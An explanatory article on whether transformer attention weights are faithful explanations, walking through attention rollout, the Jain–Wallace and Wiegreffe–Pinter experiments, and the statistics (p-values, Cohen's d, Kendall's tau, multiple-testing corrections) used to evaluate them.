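# Do attention weights explain a transformer's decisions? Statistical tests of attention-based explanations

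## Attention weights, explanations and the statistics used to test them

A transformer is a neural network that takes its input as a sequence of pieces, such as words or word fragments in a text, square patches of an image, or successive measurements in a recording. Today's large language models are transformers, and researchers in biology and medicine use them to study proteins, cells and scans. Numbers called attention weights set how much each piece contributes to the network's next computation. A user can colour a sentence or a scan by these weights, and many people treat the coloured map as an explanation of the model's decision. Researchers have disputed this interpretation since 2019, mostly with statistical tests.

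### How a transformer computes its weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a system for translation. Each piece of input, or token, enters a layer as a vector, a list of numbers. The layer multiplies this vector by three matrices learned in training and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key (multiply entry by entry, then add) gives a score for how well the two match. The whole operation fits on one line:

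Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights in each row are positive and sum to 1.

Suppose the tokens are "film", "was" and "dull", with d = 4, and the query of "dull" has dot products of 2, 0 and 4 with the three keys. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives 1, 0 and 2. Exponentiating these gives 2.718, 1 and 7.389, which add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that sum gives attention weights of 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. If each value is, for simplicity, a single number (1.0 for "film", 0.5 for "was" and −2.0 for "dull"), the output at this position is 0.245 × 1.0 + 0.090 × 0.5 + 0.665 × (−2.0) = −1.04.

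Each token contributes its weight multiplied by its value, so if the value of "dull" had been 0, that token would have added nothing to the output despite receiving two thirds of the attention. The sharpness of the attention map also depends partly on a design constant. Without the division by √d, the same scores would give much more concentrated weights of 0.117, 0.016 and 0.867. Vaswani and colleagues included the division to help training, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large and they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients, the signals a network learns from, almost vanish.

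### From hundreds of matrices to one map

A real model performs this operation many times. It stacks several layers, and each layer has several heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step with their own learned matrices. The original transformer had six layers of eight heads in its encoder, the half that reads the input. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads and LLaMA-3.2-3B has 28 layers of 24, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). For a single input, they therefore produce 144 and 672 attention matrices respectively. An input of 100 tokens fills each matrix with up to 10,000 weights. That is too many for a person to inspect, so anyone who shows a single attention map has first chosen a way to reduce them.

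The simplest choice is to average the heads of one layer, often the last, and plot one row of the result. In a classifier this is usually the row of a special classification token, since many models compute the class from that token's final vector. Averaging can hide a specialised head. If one head of eight puts a weight of 0.9 on a word and the other seven put 0.1 on it, the average is only 0.2.

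A deeper difficulty is that above the first layer the positions no longer correspond to single words. By then the vector at "was" also contains material from "film" and "dull", and a high weight on that position may have little to do with the word "was". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. The method also accounts for the skip connection, also called the residual connection, which adds each layer's input to its output and so carries every token's old vector upward alongside the new material. Rollout has three steps:

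1. Average the heads of each layer into one matrix W.
2. Replace W with A = 0.5W + 0.5I. The identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, stands for the skip connection.
3. Multiply the matrices A of all layers together.

The multiplication is a sum over paths, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) illustrates with three tokens. Suppose that in the second layer "dull" has weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 on "film", "was" and "dull", which become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 after step 2. Suppose also that in the first layer the weights on "film" are 0.6 from "film" itself, 0.8 from "was" and 0.4 from "dull", which become 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The share of "film" in the second-layer vector of "dull" is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28, compared with a raw second-layer weight of 0.20. More than half of the 0.28 comes through the position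 of "dull".

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. They then compared the ranking of words by this effect with their ranking by attention, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Raw attention scored 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last, while rollout through all six layers scored 0.71. Rollout had little advantage on a sentiment classifier, where the comparison was with input gradients, which measure how steeply the output responds to small changes in a word's vector. Raw attention in the last layer scored 0.09 and rollout 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema urged caution because the method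 makes simplifying assumptions. It treats every weight as a share of information, regardless of the size of the value vector it multiplies, and it leaves out the feed-forward networks that transform each vector between attention steps.

Rollout also contains no term for the class, so the product of the matrices is the same whichever output a user wants explained. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes the resulting maps in image models as noisy and "class-agnostic", and shows a picture of two animals in which rollout highlights both although the prediction concerns one.

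### Why the weights look like explanations

Researchers were interpreting attention weights before the transformer existed. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) added attention over the source sentence to a translation network and plotted the weights for English sentences and their French translations. In the plot for "European Economic Area", the French word "zone" aligns with "Area", skipping the two English words before it, as a bilingual reader would match them. They took these plots to show which source positions were more important for each translated word. Vaswani and colleagues later mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of the transformer's design.

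Translation is a favorable case because a reader can check the weights against a known correspondence between words. A classifier that reads 200 words and outputs "negative" offers no such correspondence, but people interpreted its weights the same way. The weights were appealing because they required no extra computation and looked like percentages. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, also point out that the weights link the input to the rest of the network and that training adjusts them for the task. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, add that researchers rarely stated the underlying assumption, that strongly attended tokens matter for the decision, even as pictures of attention became ubiquitous. Textbooks still include a mild form of this assumption. For example, the monograph *Attention Mechanisms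 in Neural Networks* (2026) lists "some interpretability" among the advantages of attention.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides terms for analyzing this assumption. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. A faithful heat map marks the parts of the input on which the output depended. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation that has nothing to do with the model's computation, and who would be better off with no explanation.

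They also conclude that human approval cannot be evidence of faithfulness, which many studies had ignored. In their example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking maps and make better decisions, even though every map would be false as an account of the model. Comparison with human annotations has the same defect, because a map can match the region that a radiologist outlined while the model relied on something outside it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make this point about overlap scores in general in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

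An attention map can be tested as a claim about the model. In an erasure test, the experimenter removes the part of the input that the map marks as most relevant and measures how much the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against expecting a clear yes or no from such tests. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. They recommend asking for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. This seems right, so a result for one sentiment classifier does not automatically carry over to a protein model.

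### Three questions

Studies of attention often report one kind of evidence and draw a conclusion that needs another. It helps to separate three questions.

1. Does attention differ between the classes? One compares the weights on some word, region or measurement in samples of class A with those in samples of class B.
2. Does the attended input carry real class information? Here one examines the data, if need be without any model, to see whether the attended part differs between the classes in a way that would hold up outside this dataset.
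3. Does the model's output depend on the attended input? To find out, one has to intervene, for instance with an erasure test.

Only an answer about dependence bears directly on faithfulness. An invented example shows how the answers come apart. A model sorts customer reviews into satisfied and dissatisfied. Its average weight on the closing full stop is 0.30 in satisfied reviews and 0.24 in dissatisfied ones, a gap too wide to blame on chance. So attention differs between the classes. But every review ends in the same full stop, and the character carries no information about anyone's satisfaction. (The vector at that position, higher up in the network, may well carry some, because it has absorbed material from other words. A map drawn over the text hides the distinction.)

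Now suppose that the model's attention in dissatisfied reviews goes mainly to the word "refund", which 40% of dissatisfied customers use but only 5% of satisfied ones do. This word does carry class information. But when an experimenter deletes it from one review, the predicted probability of dissatisfaction drops only from 0.97 to 0.96, because the remaining words "broken" and "never again" are enough for the prediction. The output for this review hardly depended on the word with the highest weight.

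A model's dependence on part of its input does not guarantee that the part carries real information, either. If most complaints in the training data came from one website and ended with its standard footer, a model could rely entirely on the footer and fail on complaints from anywhere else.

### Group tests, p-values and Cohen's d

A claim that attention differs between classes rests on a group test, a statistical test of whether a quantity differs between two groups of samples. In the full-stop example, suppose the experimenter has 50 reviews of each class, and the weights within each class have a standard deviation of 0.10. The means of two random samples of reviews usually differ somewhat by chance, so a gap of 0.06 must be compared with the gap that chance alone would produce.

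The usual test starts with a null hypothesis, here that the average weight is the same in both classes. The p-value is the probability of a test result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true. Researchers conventionally call a result "significant" when p is 0.05 or less. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misreadings of p-values and related statistics, several of which appear in work on attention. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, because the calculation assumes that it is true. A large p-value does not show that there is no difference, and a small one may arise because another assumption failed. For example, the samples are not independent when someone counts many segments from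 one patient as separate cases (pseudoreplication). *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found these errors even among people with advanced statistical training.

The t-test is the standard way to get a p-value for the difference between two means. It divides that difference by its standard error, which is estimated from the scatter within the groups. For the reviews, the standard error is 0.10 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.02, so t = 0.06 / 0.02 = 3.0, and p is about 0.003.

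That calculation includes the number of samples, which can dominate the result. *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* (Peres, 2025) gives a medical example in which active and sedentary people differ by 0.3 mmol/L in mean blood glucose, with a standard deviation of 0.6. With 10 people per group, p is 0.278; with 50 per group and the same means and standard deviation, it is 0.014. Attention studies can have far larger samples, because every token of every input supplies a weight. If the class means were 0.242 and 0.240, with the same standard deviation of 0.10, then 50,000 independent weights per class would give p of about 0.002, even though no reader of the map could see the difference.

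An effect size measures how large a difference is, apart from how surely it differs from zero. The most common one for two groups is Cohen's d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

M₁ and M₂ are the group means, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, n₁ and n₂ the sample sizes, and s is the pooled standard deviation, a kind of average of s₁ and s₂. In the review example both standard deviations are 0.10, so s = 0.10 and d = (0.30 − 0.24) / 0.10 = 0.6, which means that the means are 0.6 standard deviations apart. If the weights follow bell curves, a randomly chosen satisfied review has a higher weight on its full stop than a randomly chosen dissatisfied one about 66% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The two groups overlap heavily even though p = 0.003. In the example with 50,000 weights per class, d is 0.02.

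When a paper reports only a t-value and the group sizes, a reader can calculate the effect size as d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) gives this formula along with the definition of d. For the reviews, t is 3.0 and the square root is 0.2, so d is 0.6.

Many papers call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, following conventions that the psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested as benchmarks. Lakens calls these labels arbitrary and notes that an intervention with d = 0.1 would matter a great deal if it reliably reduced suicides. With attention weights, it is at least as easy to overrate a large d. In an input of 500 tokens the average weight is 0.002, and if the weights on a token have a standard deviation of only 0.0005, a "large" d of 0.8 is a shift of 0.0004. Testing whether such a shift changes the output at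 all requires an intervention on the weights.

### Ranks, shuffles and many tests at once

The t-test works best when the values in each group roughly follow a bell curve. Attention weights often do not, because they cannot be negative and a few large weights may occur among many near zero. The Mann-Whitney U test does not require a bell curve because it uses only the order of the values. It pairs every sample in one group with every sample in the other and counts how often the first group's value is higher. In an example from Peres, two groups of 10 people form 100 pairs and U = 35, so one group has the higher value in 35% of the pairs and the other in 65%. This percentage is also an effect size, called the probability of superiority. People often describe the test as a comparison of medians, but according to *Analyzing lognormal data*, this is correct only if the two distributions have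 the same shape. Two groups with the same typical weight but different spreads can also produce a small p-value.

A permutation test builds its reference distribution from the data. If the class labels made no difference, shuffling them would produce differences about as large as the observed one. The experimenter shuffles the labels many times and recomputes the difference each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that match or exceed the observed result. *How do my distributions differ?* traces the idea to R. A. Fisher in the 1930s and notes that it works with any statistic. This is useful for attention because few textbooks give a formula for the null distribution of, say, the overlap between a rollout map and a known region.

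*A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora* gives an example in which three pages by one author contain 70, 74 and 72 different words, and three pages by another contain 67, 69 and 71. The means differ by 3. Of 1,000 random shuffles of the six pages, 100 gave a difference at least that large, so p = 0.10. There are only 20 ways to assign three of the six pages to each author, and in two of them the first author's mean is higher by at least 3, which confirms the p-value. With so few pages, this one-sided test cannot give a p-value below 1 in 20, however large the difference.

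Correcting for multiple tests also matters particularly for transformers, because it is tempting to test every component. At a threshold of 0.05, a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real effect. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, as *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* tabulates. Someone who tests all 144 heads of a small GPT-2 for a class difference at this threshold should expect about seven "significant" heads even if no head responds to the class.

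The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which for 144 heads gives 0.05 / 144, or about 0.00035. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but the tests miss more real differences. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on, where m is the number of tests. It then counts every result up to the last one that passes as significant.

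An example from *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* shows the difference between the two methods. Of ten genes, four have p-values below 0.05: 0.0001, 0.001, 0.006 and 0.03. Without correction, all four would count as significant. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, which keeps two genes. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps three, because 0.006 is below its third threshold of 0.015 but 0.03 is above its fourth, 0.02. Readers can't make this calculation for an attention study that reports a handful of interesting heads without saying how many were tested.

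## Attention compared with other measures of word importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the assumption that words with high attention weights are responsible for a model's output. As far as they knew, nobody had formally evaluated it. They concluded that attention weights largely fail as explanations, at least in the kind of network they studied.

### The model and the two conditions

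Their main model is not a transformer but a BiLSTM, or bidirectional long short-term memory network. It reads a text one word at a time, once from left to right and once from right to left, and keeps a running summary in each direction. The two summaries at a word together form a vector, the hidden state. A single attention layer scores every hidden state, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the model computes its prediction from the weighted sum:

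ŷ = σ(θ · Σ αₜhₜ)

Here hₜ is the hidden state at word t, αₜ is its attention weight, θ is a learned vector, and σ converts the result into a probability. With one layer and one head, the model produces only one row of weights, so no one has to decide how to combine hundreds of matrices. The mixing problem remains because each hidden state can contain information from the whole text.

For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained a much simpler "averaging" encoder, which computes each hₜ from word t alone. They trained both encoders to classify sentiment in the short sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and in longer IMDB movie reviews, sort news stories and sports posts by topic, find reports of drug side effects in tweets, and perform two diagnostic tasks with hospital discharge notes. Other versions answered questions about short texts or judged whether one sentence follows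 from another.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) proposes two conditions that attention should meet if it explains predictions faithfully. First, the weights should correlate with other measures of how important each word is. Second, different weights should lead to correspondingly different predictions. If they do not, the alternative weights would explain the prediction just as well as the original ones.

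### Rank agreement with gradients and deletions

To test the first condition, Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures. One was the input gradient, calculated with the attention weights held fixed. The other was the leave-one-out effect, the change in the output when the experimenter deletes a single word. They measured this change by the total variation distance between the two output distributions p and q:

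TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

With two classes, this distance is the size of the change in either class's probability. Deleting "refund" lowered a probability from 0.97 to 0.96, so the distance is ½ × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01.

They then ranked the words of each text by attention and by the other measure and computed Kendall's tau. This statistic checks every pair of words. A pair is concordant if both measures put its words in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. Weisstein, in *Kendall Tau*, gives the formula for C concordant and D discordant pairs among n words, when there are no ties:

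τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Suppose the words of "The film was dull" have attention weights of 0.05, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.60 and leave-one-out effects of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40. The two measures rank five of the six word pairs in the same order and differ only on "film" and "was", so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. τ is easy to interpret as an effect size because the share of concordant pairs is (1 + τ)/2, which is 83% in this example. When τ is 0, the measures rank half the pairs in the same order, as expected by chance.

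The table gives the mean τ for some of the datasets. Where there are two numbers, they are for the two classes.

| Dataset | Average words | BiLSTM: attention and gradients | Share of texts significant | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Averaging encoder: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 59% / 58% | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 100% / 99% | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
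| Baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 31% / 48% | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes (no / yes) | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 100% / 100% | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Anemia (acute / chronic) | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 100% / 100% | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| CNN news questions | 761 | 0.20 | 99% | 0.16 | 0.48 |

In the BiLSTM, attention and gradients typically agree on about 70% of word pairs, but on just over half in the sports posts. In the averaging encoder, they agree on 83% to 90% in the classification tasks.

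Part of that advantage follows from how the gradient is calculated. With the weights held fixed, the gradient for word t is proportional to the sum over all positions s of αₛ times the response of hₛ to word t. In the averaging encoder, only hₜ responds to word t, so the sum has a single term and αₜ is a factor of the gradient itself. In the BiLSTM, every hidden state may respond, and αₜ multiplies only one of many terms. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing of information across words caused the poor agreement. Attention also agreed better with leave-one-out effects in the averaging encoder, where the mean τ was about 0.375 higher than in the BiLSTM.

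### Significance and effect size in short and long texts

In the first two rows of the table, the mean τ is almost the same for SST and IMDB, but τ is significant in fewer than 60% of the SST sentences and in nearly all the IMDB reviews. Because the effect sizes are so similar, the higher share of significant results doesn't mean that attention tracks importance much better in long reviews.

The difference comes from the number of words. The entry *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the variance of τ when the two rankings are unrelated:

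Var(τ) = 2(2n + 5) / [9n(n − 1)]

For n = 19, the variance of τ is 86/3,078 = 0.028, so the standard deviation is 0.167. A τ of 0.40 is then 0.40/0.167 = 2.4 standard deviations from zero, only a little beyond the usual threshold of 1.96. For n = 179, the standard deviation is 0.050, and a τ of 0.37 is 7.4 standard deviations from zero. To be significant, τ must exceed about 0.33 in a 19-word sentence, 0.10 in a 179-word review and 0.03 in a diabetes note of average length. A τ of 0.03 means that the two rankings agree on the order of 51.5% of word pairs.

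These thresholds nearly reproduce the published shares. In one class of SST, τ has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.21 across sentences. If the values followed a bell curve and every sentence had 19 words, 63% of the values would exceed the threshold of 0.33. Jain and Wallace found that 59% were significant. They point out that the share of significant texts depends largely on text length.

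A correlation also clearly exists in SST, despite the 59%. That class has 863 test sentences, so the standard error of its mean τ is about 0.21/√863 = 0.007, and the mean is more than 50 standard errors from zero. Both datasets show real but moderate correlations of nearly equal size. These results don't establish whether the correlations are large enough for attention to serve as an explanation, and Jain and Wallace admit that any required value would be subjective.

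The significance test also assumes independent observations, but the words in a text are not independent. Neighbouring hidden states share most of their context, so attention and gradients may rise and fall together over whole phrases. Weisstein reports an extreme case that Xie and Zhu proved in November 2026. For two unrelated random walks (series in which each value is the last one plus a random step), the variance of τ approaches about 0.108, rather than zero, as the series get longer. Values around ±0.33 are therefore ordinary, and the usual test rejects independence for nearly every pair of long walks. Attention weights are not random walks, but the near-perfect significance rates for long documents probably overstate the evidence in any single document.

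### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

For the second condition, Jain and Wallace changed the weights directly. In the shuffling test, they kept a text's hidden states fixed, randomly reordered its attention weights, and recomputed the prediction. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median total variation distance from the original output. The test measures how far this intervention moves the model's output, unlike permutation tests that produce p-values.

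In many texts, shuffling the attention weights hardly changed the output, even when one word had held a large share of the attention. In one negative review, which contains the phrase "what a waste of time", "waste" stands out on the attention map. The model gave the review a probability of 0.01 of being positive, and shuffling changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Because the prediction depends on a weighted sum, each position can be summarised by one number, θ · hₜ. Suppose three positions have values of −4.4, −4.6 and −4.8. Whatever the weights, the sum lies between −4.8 and −4.4, and σ turns it into a probability between 0.008 and 0.012. The BiLSTM has already spread the information that determines the prediction across all positions, so the attention weights barely affect the result.

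Shuffling tries weights at random. Jain and Wallace also searched for what they called adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but leave the prediction almost unchanged. To compare two sets of weights, α and β, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α‖m) + ½ KL(β‖m), where m = (α + β)/2 and KL(α‖m) = Σ αₜ ln(αₜ/mₜ)

The divergence is 0 for identical weights. For a two-word text with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, swapping the weights gives 0.37. If one set puts all its weight on words that have zero weight in the other, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for texts of any length. The search used gradient-based optimisation to maximise this divergence for each text, while penalising any change in the output beyond a total variation distance of 0.01 for classification or 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers.

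For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. Such weights were only slightly harder to find when the original attention had a strong peak. In the review about the waste of time, the adversarial weights emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a map that highlights either one is misleading.

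The experiment shows that the prediction did not depend on this particular distribution of weights, which undermines any claim that the attention map is the reason for the output. It does not show that the word "waste" was unimportant. The hidden states stayed fixed throughout, and the one at "was" may already have contained information about "waste" from elsewhere in the review. Only deleting the word would show whether the prediction depended on it.

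Some of the examples are also less striking than they look. In one of the question-answering tasks, the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes how the adversarial weights move from "garden" in Sandra's sentence to "garden" in John's, with almost no effect on the output. But both positions hold the correct answer, so there is little reason to expect the model's answer to change.

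Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that the model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that a prediction may have several valid explanations, of which attention shows one. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) based their reply partly on the first point, arguing that a fair test must take all elements of the model into account.

### The exception in the diabetes notes

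The results differed for hospital notes that the model classified as diabetic. Shuffling the weights caused large changes in the prediction, and the search found only weights similar to the originals. For notes without diabetes, the search again found very different weights that left the output intact. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the predicted probability drops considerably when the model gives them too little attention. Notes without diabetes contain no word that signals its absence as clearly, so the weights can be changed almost freely without affecting the prediction.

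The correlation test does not detect this exception. The mean τ between attention and gradients is 0.38 for the diabetic notes and 0.47 for the others, so it is lower for the class where the weights matter more. An average note has 1,858 words, which form about 1.7 million pairs, and nearly all of these pairs consist of two words that have little to do with diabetes. A model could rank the five decisive words perfectly and still have a mediocre τ because of the other words.

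### The long tail of unimportant words

This weakness of τ matters beyond the diabetes notes. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate it with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the six other words 0.01 to 0.06 in ascending order. Another gives "great" 0.80 and the other words the same small scores in descending order. Both methods single out "great", but they rank the words in opposite orders in all 15 of the 21 pairs without "great", so τ = (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. Pearson's correlation r, which uses the scores instead of their ranks, is 0.99.

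Jain and Wallace addressed this problem with a comparison. If unimportant words added noise to every ranking, they would also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out effects. Those two measures agreed better with each other than attention did with either, by more than 0.2 on average, with one exception among the datasets. The much higher values for the averaging encoder also suggest that noise alone does not explain attention's low correlations. The comparison is a good argument because the same noise affects the correlations on both sides.

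Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's r instead of Kendall's τ, partly because r was consistently higher when they compared methods of scoring words. But the two statistics have different scales, so higher values alone prove little. For normally distributed data, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the expected τ as (2/π) arcsin r. On SST, Jukić and colleagues report r = 0.54 and τ = 0.35 for two of the methods applied to a BiLSTM. The formula converts 0.54 to 0.36, so r shows no more agreement than τ there. On the longer IMDB reviews, the same two methods have r = 0.60 and τ = 0.28. That τ is well below the converted value of 0.41, which suggests that the tail of unimportant words does lower τ in long texts.

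They also tested whether mixing in the hidden states causes the disagreement. During training, they added a penalty that discouraged a text's hidden states from pointing in similar directions. This raised the average τ between methods in the BiLSTM from 0.37 to 0.77 on a question-classification task, but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.48 on another dataset. Another penalty, which kept each hidden state close to the vector of its own word, raised agreement in the BiLSTM on all four datasets. These results support the mixing explanation, at least for these networks.

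### Whether the methods should agree at all

A more basic objection is that nobody has shown that gradients or leave-one-out effects give the true importance of a word, so a low correlation with attention might come from flaws in those measures. Jain and Wallace say they do not regard these measures as "ground truth", but they argue that both have a clear meaning within the model, and that consistently poor agreement with several such measures should still make practitioners hesitate.

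Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) examined this reply in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* by repeating the comparison with newer methods and a transformer. They trained two models, a BiLSTM like the original and the compact transformer DistilBERT, on two sentiment datasets and three sentence-pair datasets. They trained each model three times and explained its predictions on 500 test texts per run. They used raw attention weights for the BiLSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT.

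The comparison covers attention and five other methods. LIME masks many random combinations of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty baseline input to the real one, and DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations for the real input with those for a baseline. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. Both approximate the same quantity, a division of the prediction among the words. The table shows mean values of τ for IMDB reviews.

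| Methods compared | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 |

In the BiLSTM, the other methods agreed with one another but not with attention, which supports what Jain and Wallace found. In DistilBERT, the other methods did not agree with one another either, so attention was not an outlier, and rollout agreed with DeepLIFT better than LIME did. Even between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, the mean τ was only 0.04 to 0.18 across the five datasets. The only moderate correlations, between about 0.4 and 0.6, were between each SHAP variant and the method it builds on. The BiLSTM results on sentence pairs fell between these two patterns, with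 much weaker agreement among the methods than on the sentiment datasets.

Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other methods. They also doubt that a single ideal ranking of words exists for the methods to recover. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", they observed that most of the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but the average rank correlation (τ) was 0.01.

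Two methods can disagree about which words matter and both be correct, because they can measure different kinds of importance. Jukić and colleagues argue instead that a trained model can have only one true ranking of importance for a given decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. But suppose a complaint contains both "broken" and "never again". Deleting either expression alone may change nothing, because the other is enough to produce the same decision. A leave-one-out test then gives both a score near zero, while LIME, which sometimes masks the two together, can give both a high score. Sarpong and Commey make the general point that disagreement is informative only when the methods share choices such as the baseline and the way of perturbing the input.

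It therefore makes sense to first ask which change to the input a user cares about, then test attention against that change. The leave-one-out correlations come closest to this, since they compare attention with how much the output changes when a word is removed. Their low values in the BiLSTM are evidence against using attention to predict the effect of deleting a single word, regardless of whether gradients are a good measure of importance. Also in 2019, Serrano and Smith removed whole sets of attended positions to see when the decision changed.

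As an alternative, Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations fit human intuition for the task. This recommendation is less convincing because such a check would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Kendall's tau can also expose a defect without an outside standard of word importance. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) used it to compare the maps that one method produces for different classes on the same text. The average τ for rollout was close to 1, as expected, because rollout has no term for the class. Raw attention did no better, while several methods that combine attention with gradients scored below 0.05. Random word scores would also give a low τ, so a low value shows only that the maps differ between classes, not that they are accurate.

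## Attention compared with uniform weights and repeated training runs

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace's paper of the same year. They found the poor rank correlations convincing but objected to the other experiment, in which Jain and Wallace found very different weights that left a prediction almost unchanged.

### Two objections to swapping the weights

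Their first objection is that attention weights are computed from the hidden states by a trained component, which learned to do so together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace disconnected the weights from this component and searched for new ones separately for each text, which gave the search a lot of freedom. An average IMDB review has 179 weights. They must sum to 1 and preserve a single output, which leaves 177 independent directions in which they can vary. Nobody had shown that a single set of network parameters could produce such weights for a whole dataset.

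Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a prediction can have several explanations, so finding another one does not refute the first. Attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". Someone looking for a sensible justification can accept one of several, but someone who asks whether the output depended on "waste" or on "was" cannot tell from two attention maps that disagree. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede this for the second, stricter sense of explanation.

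The objection about trained weights is the stronger of the two, and an experiment can settle it by training an entire network to attend elsewhere and checking whether it still makes the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter did this after three simpler tests on the same kind of BiLSTM.

### Uniform weights

They first checked whether the tasks needed attention. They fixed every attention weight in a text of n words at 1/n, trained the rest of the network as usual, and compared its F1 score with that of the ordinary model. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted positives that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds).

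| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform weights | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded the last two datasets from their further tests because a model that does equally well without attention is poorly suited to testing what attention explains. They kept SST as a borderline case.

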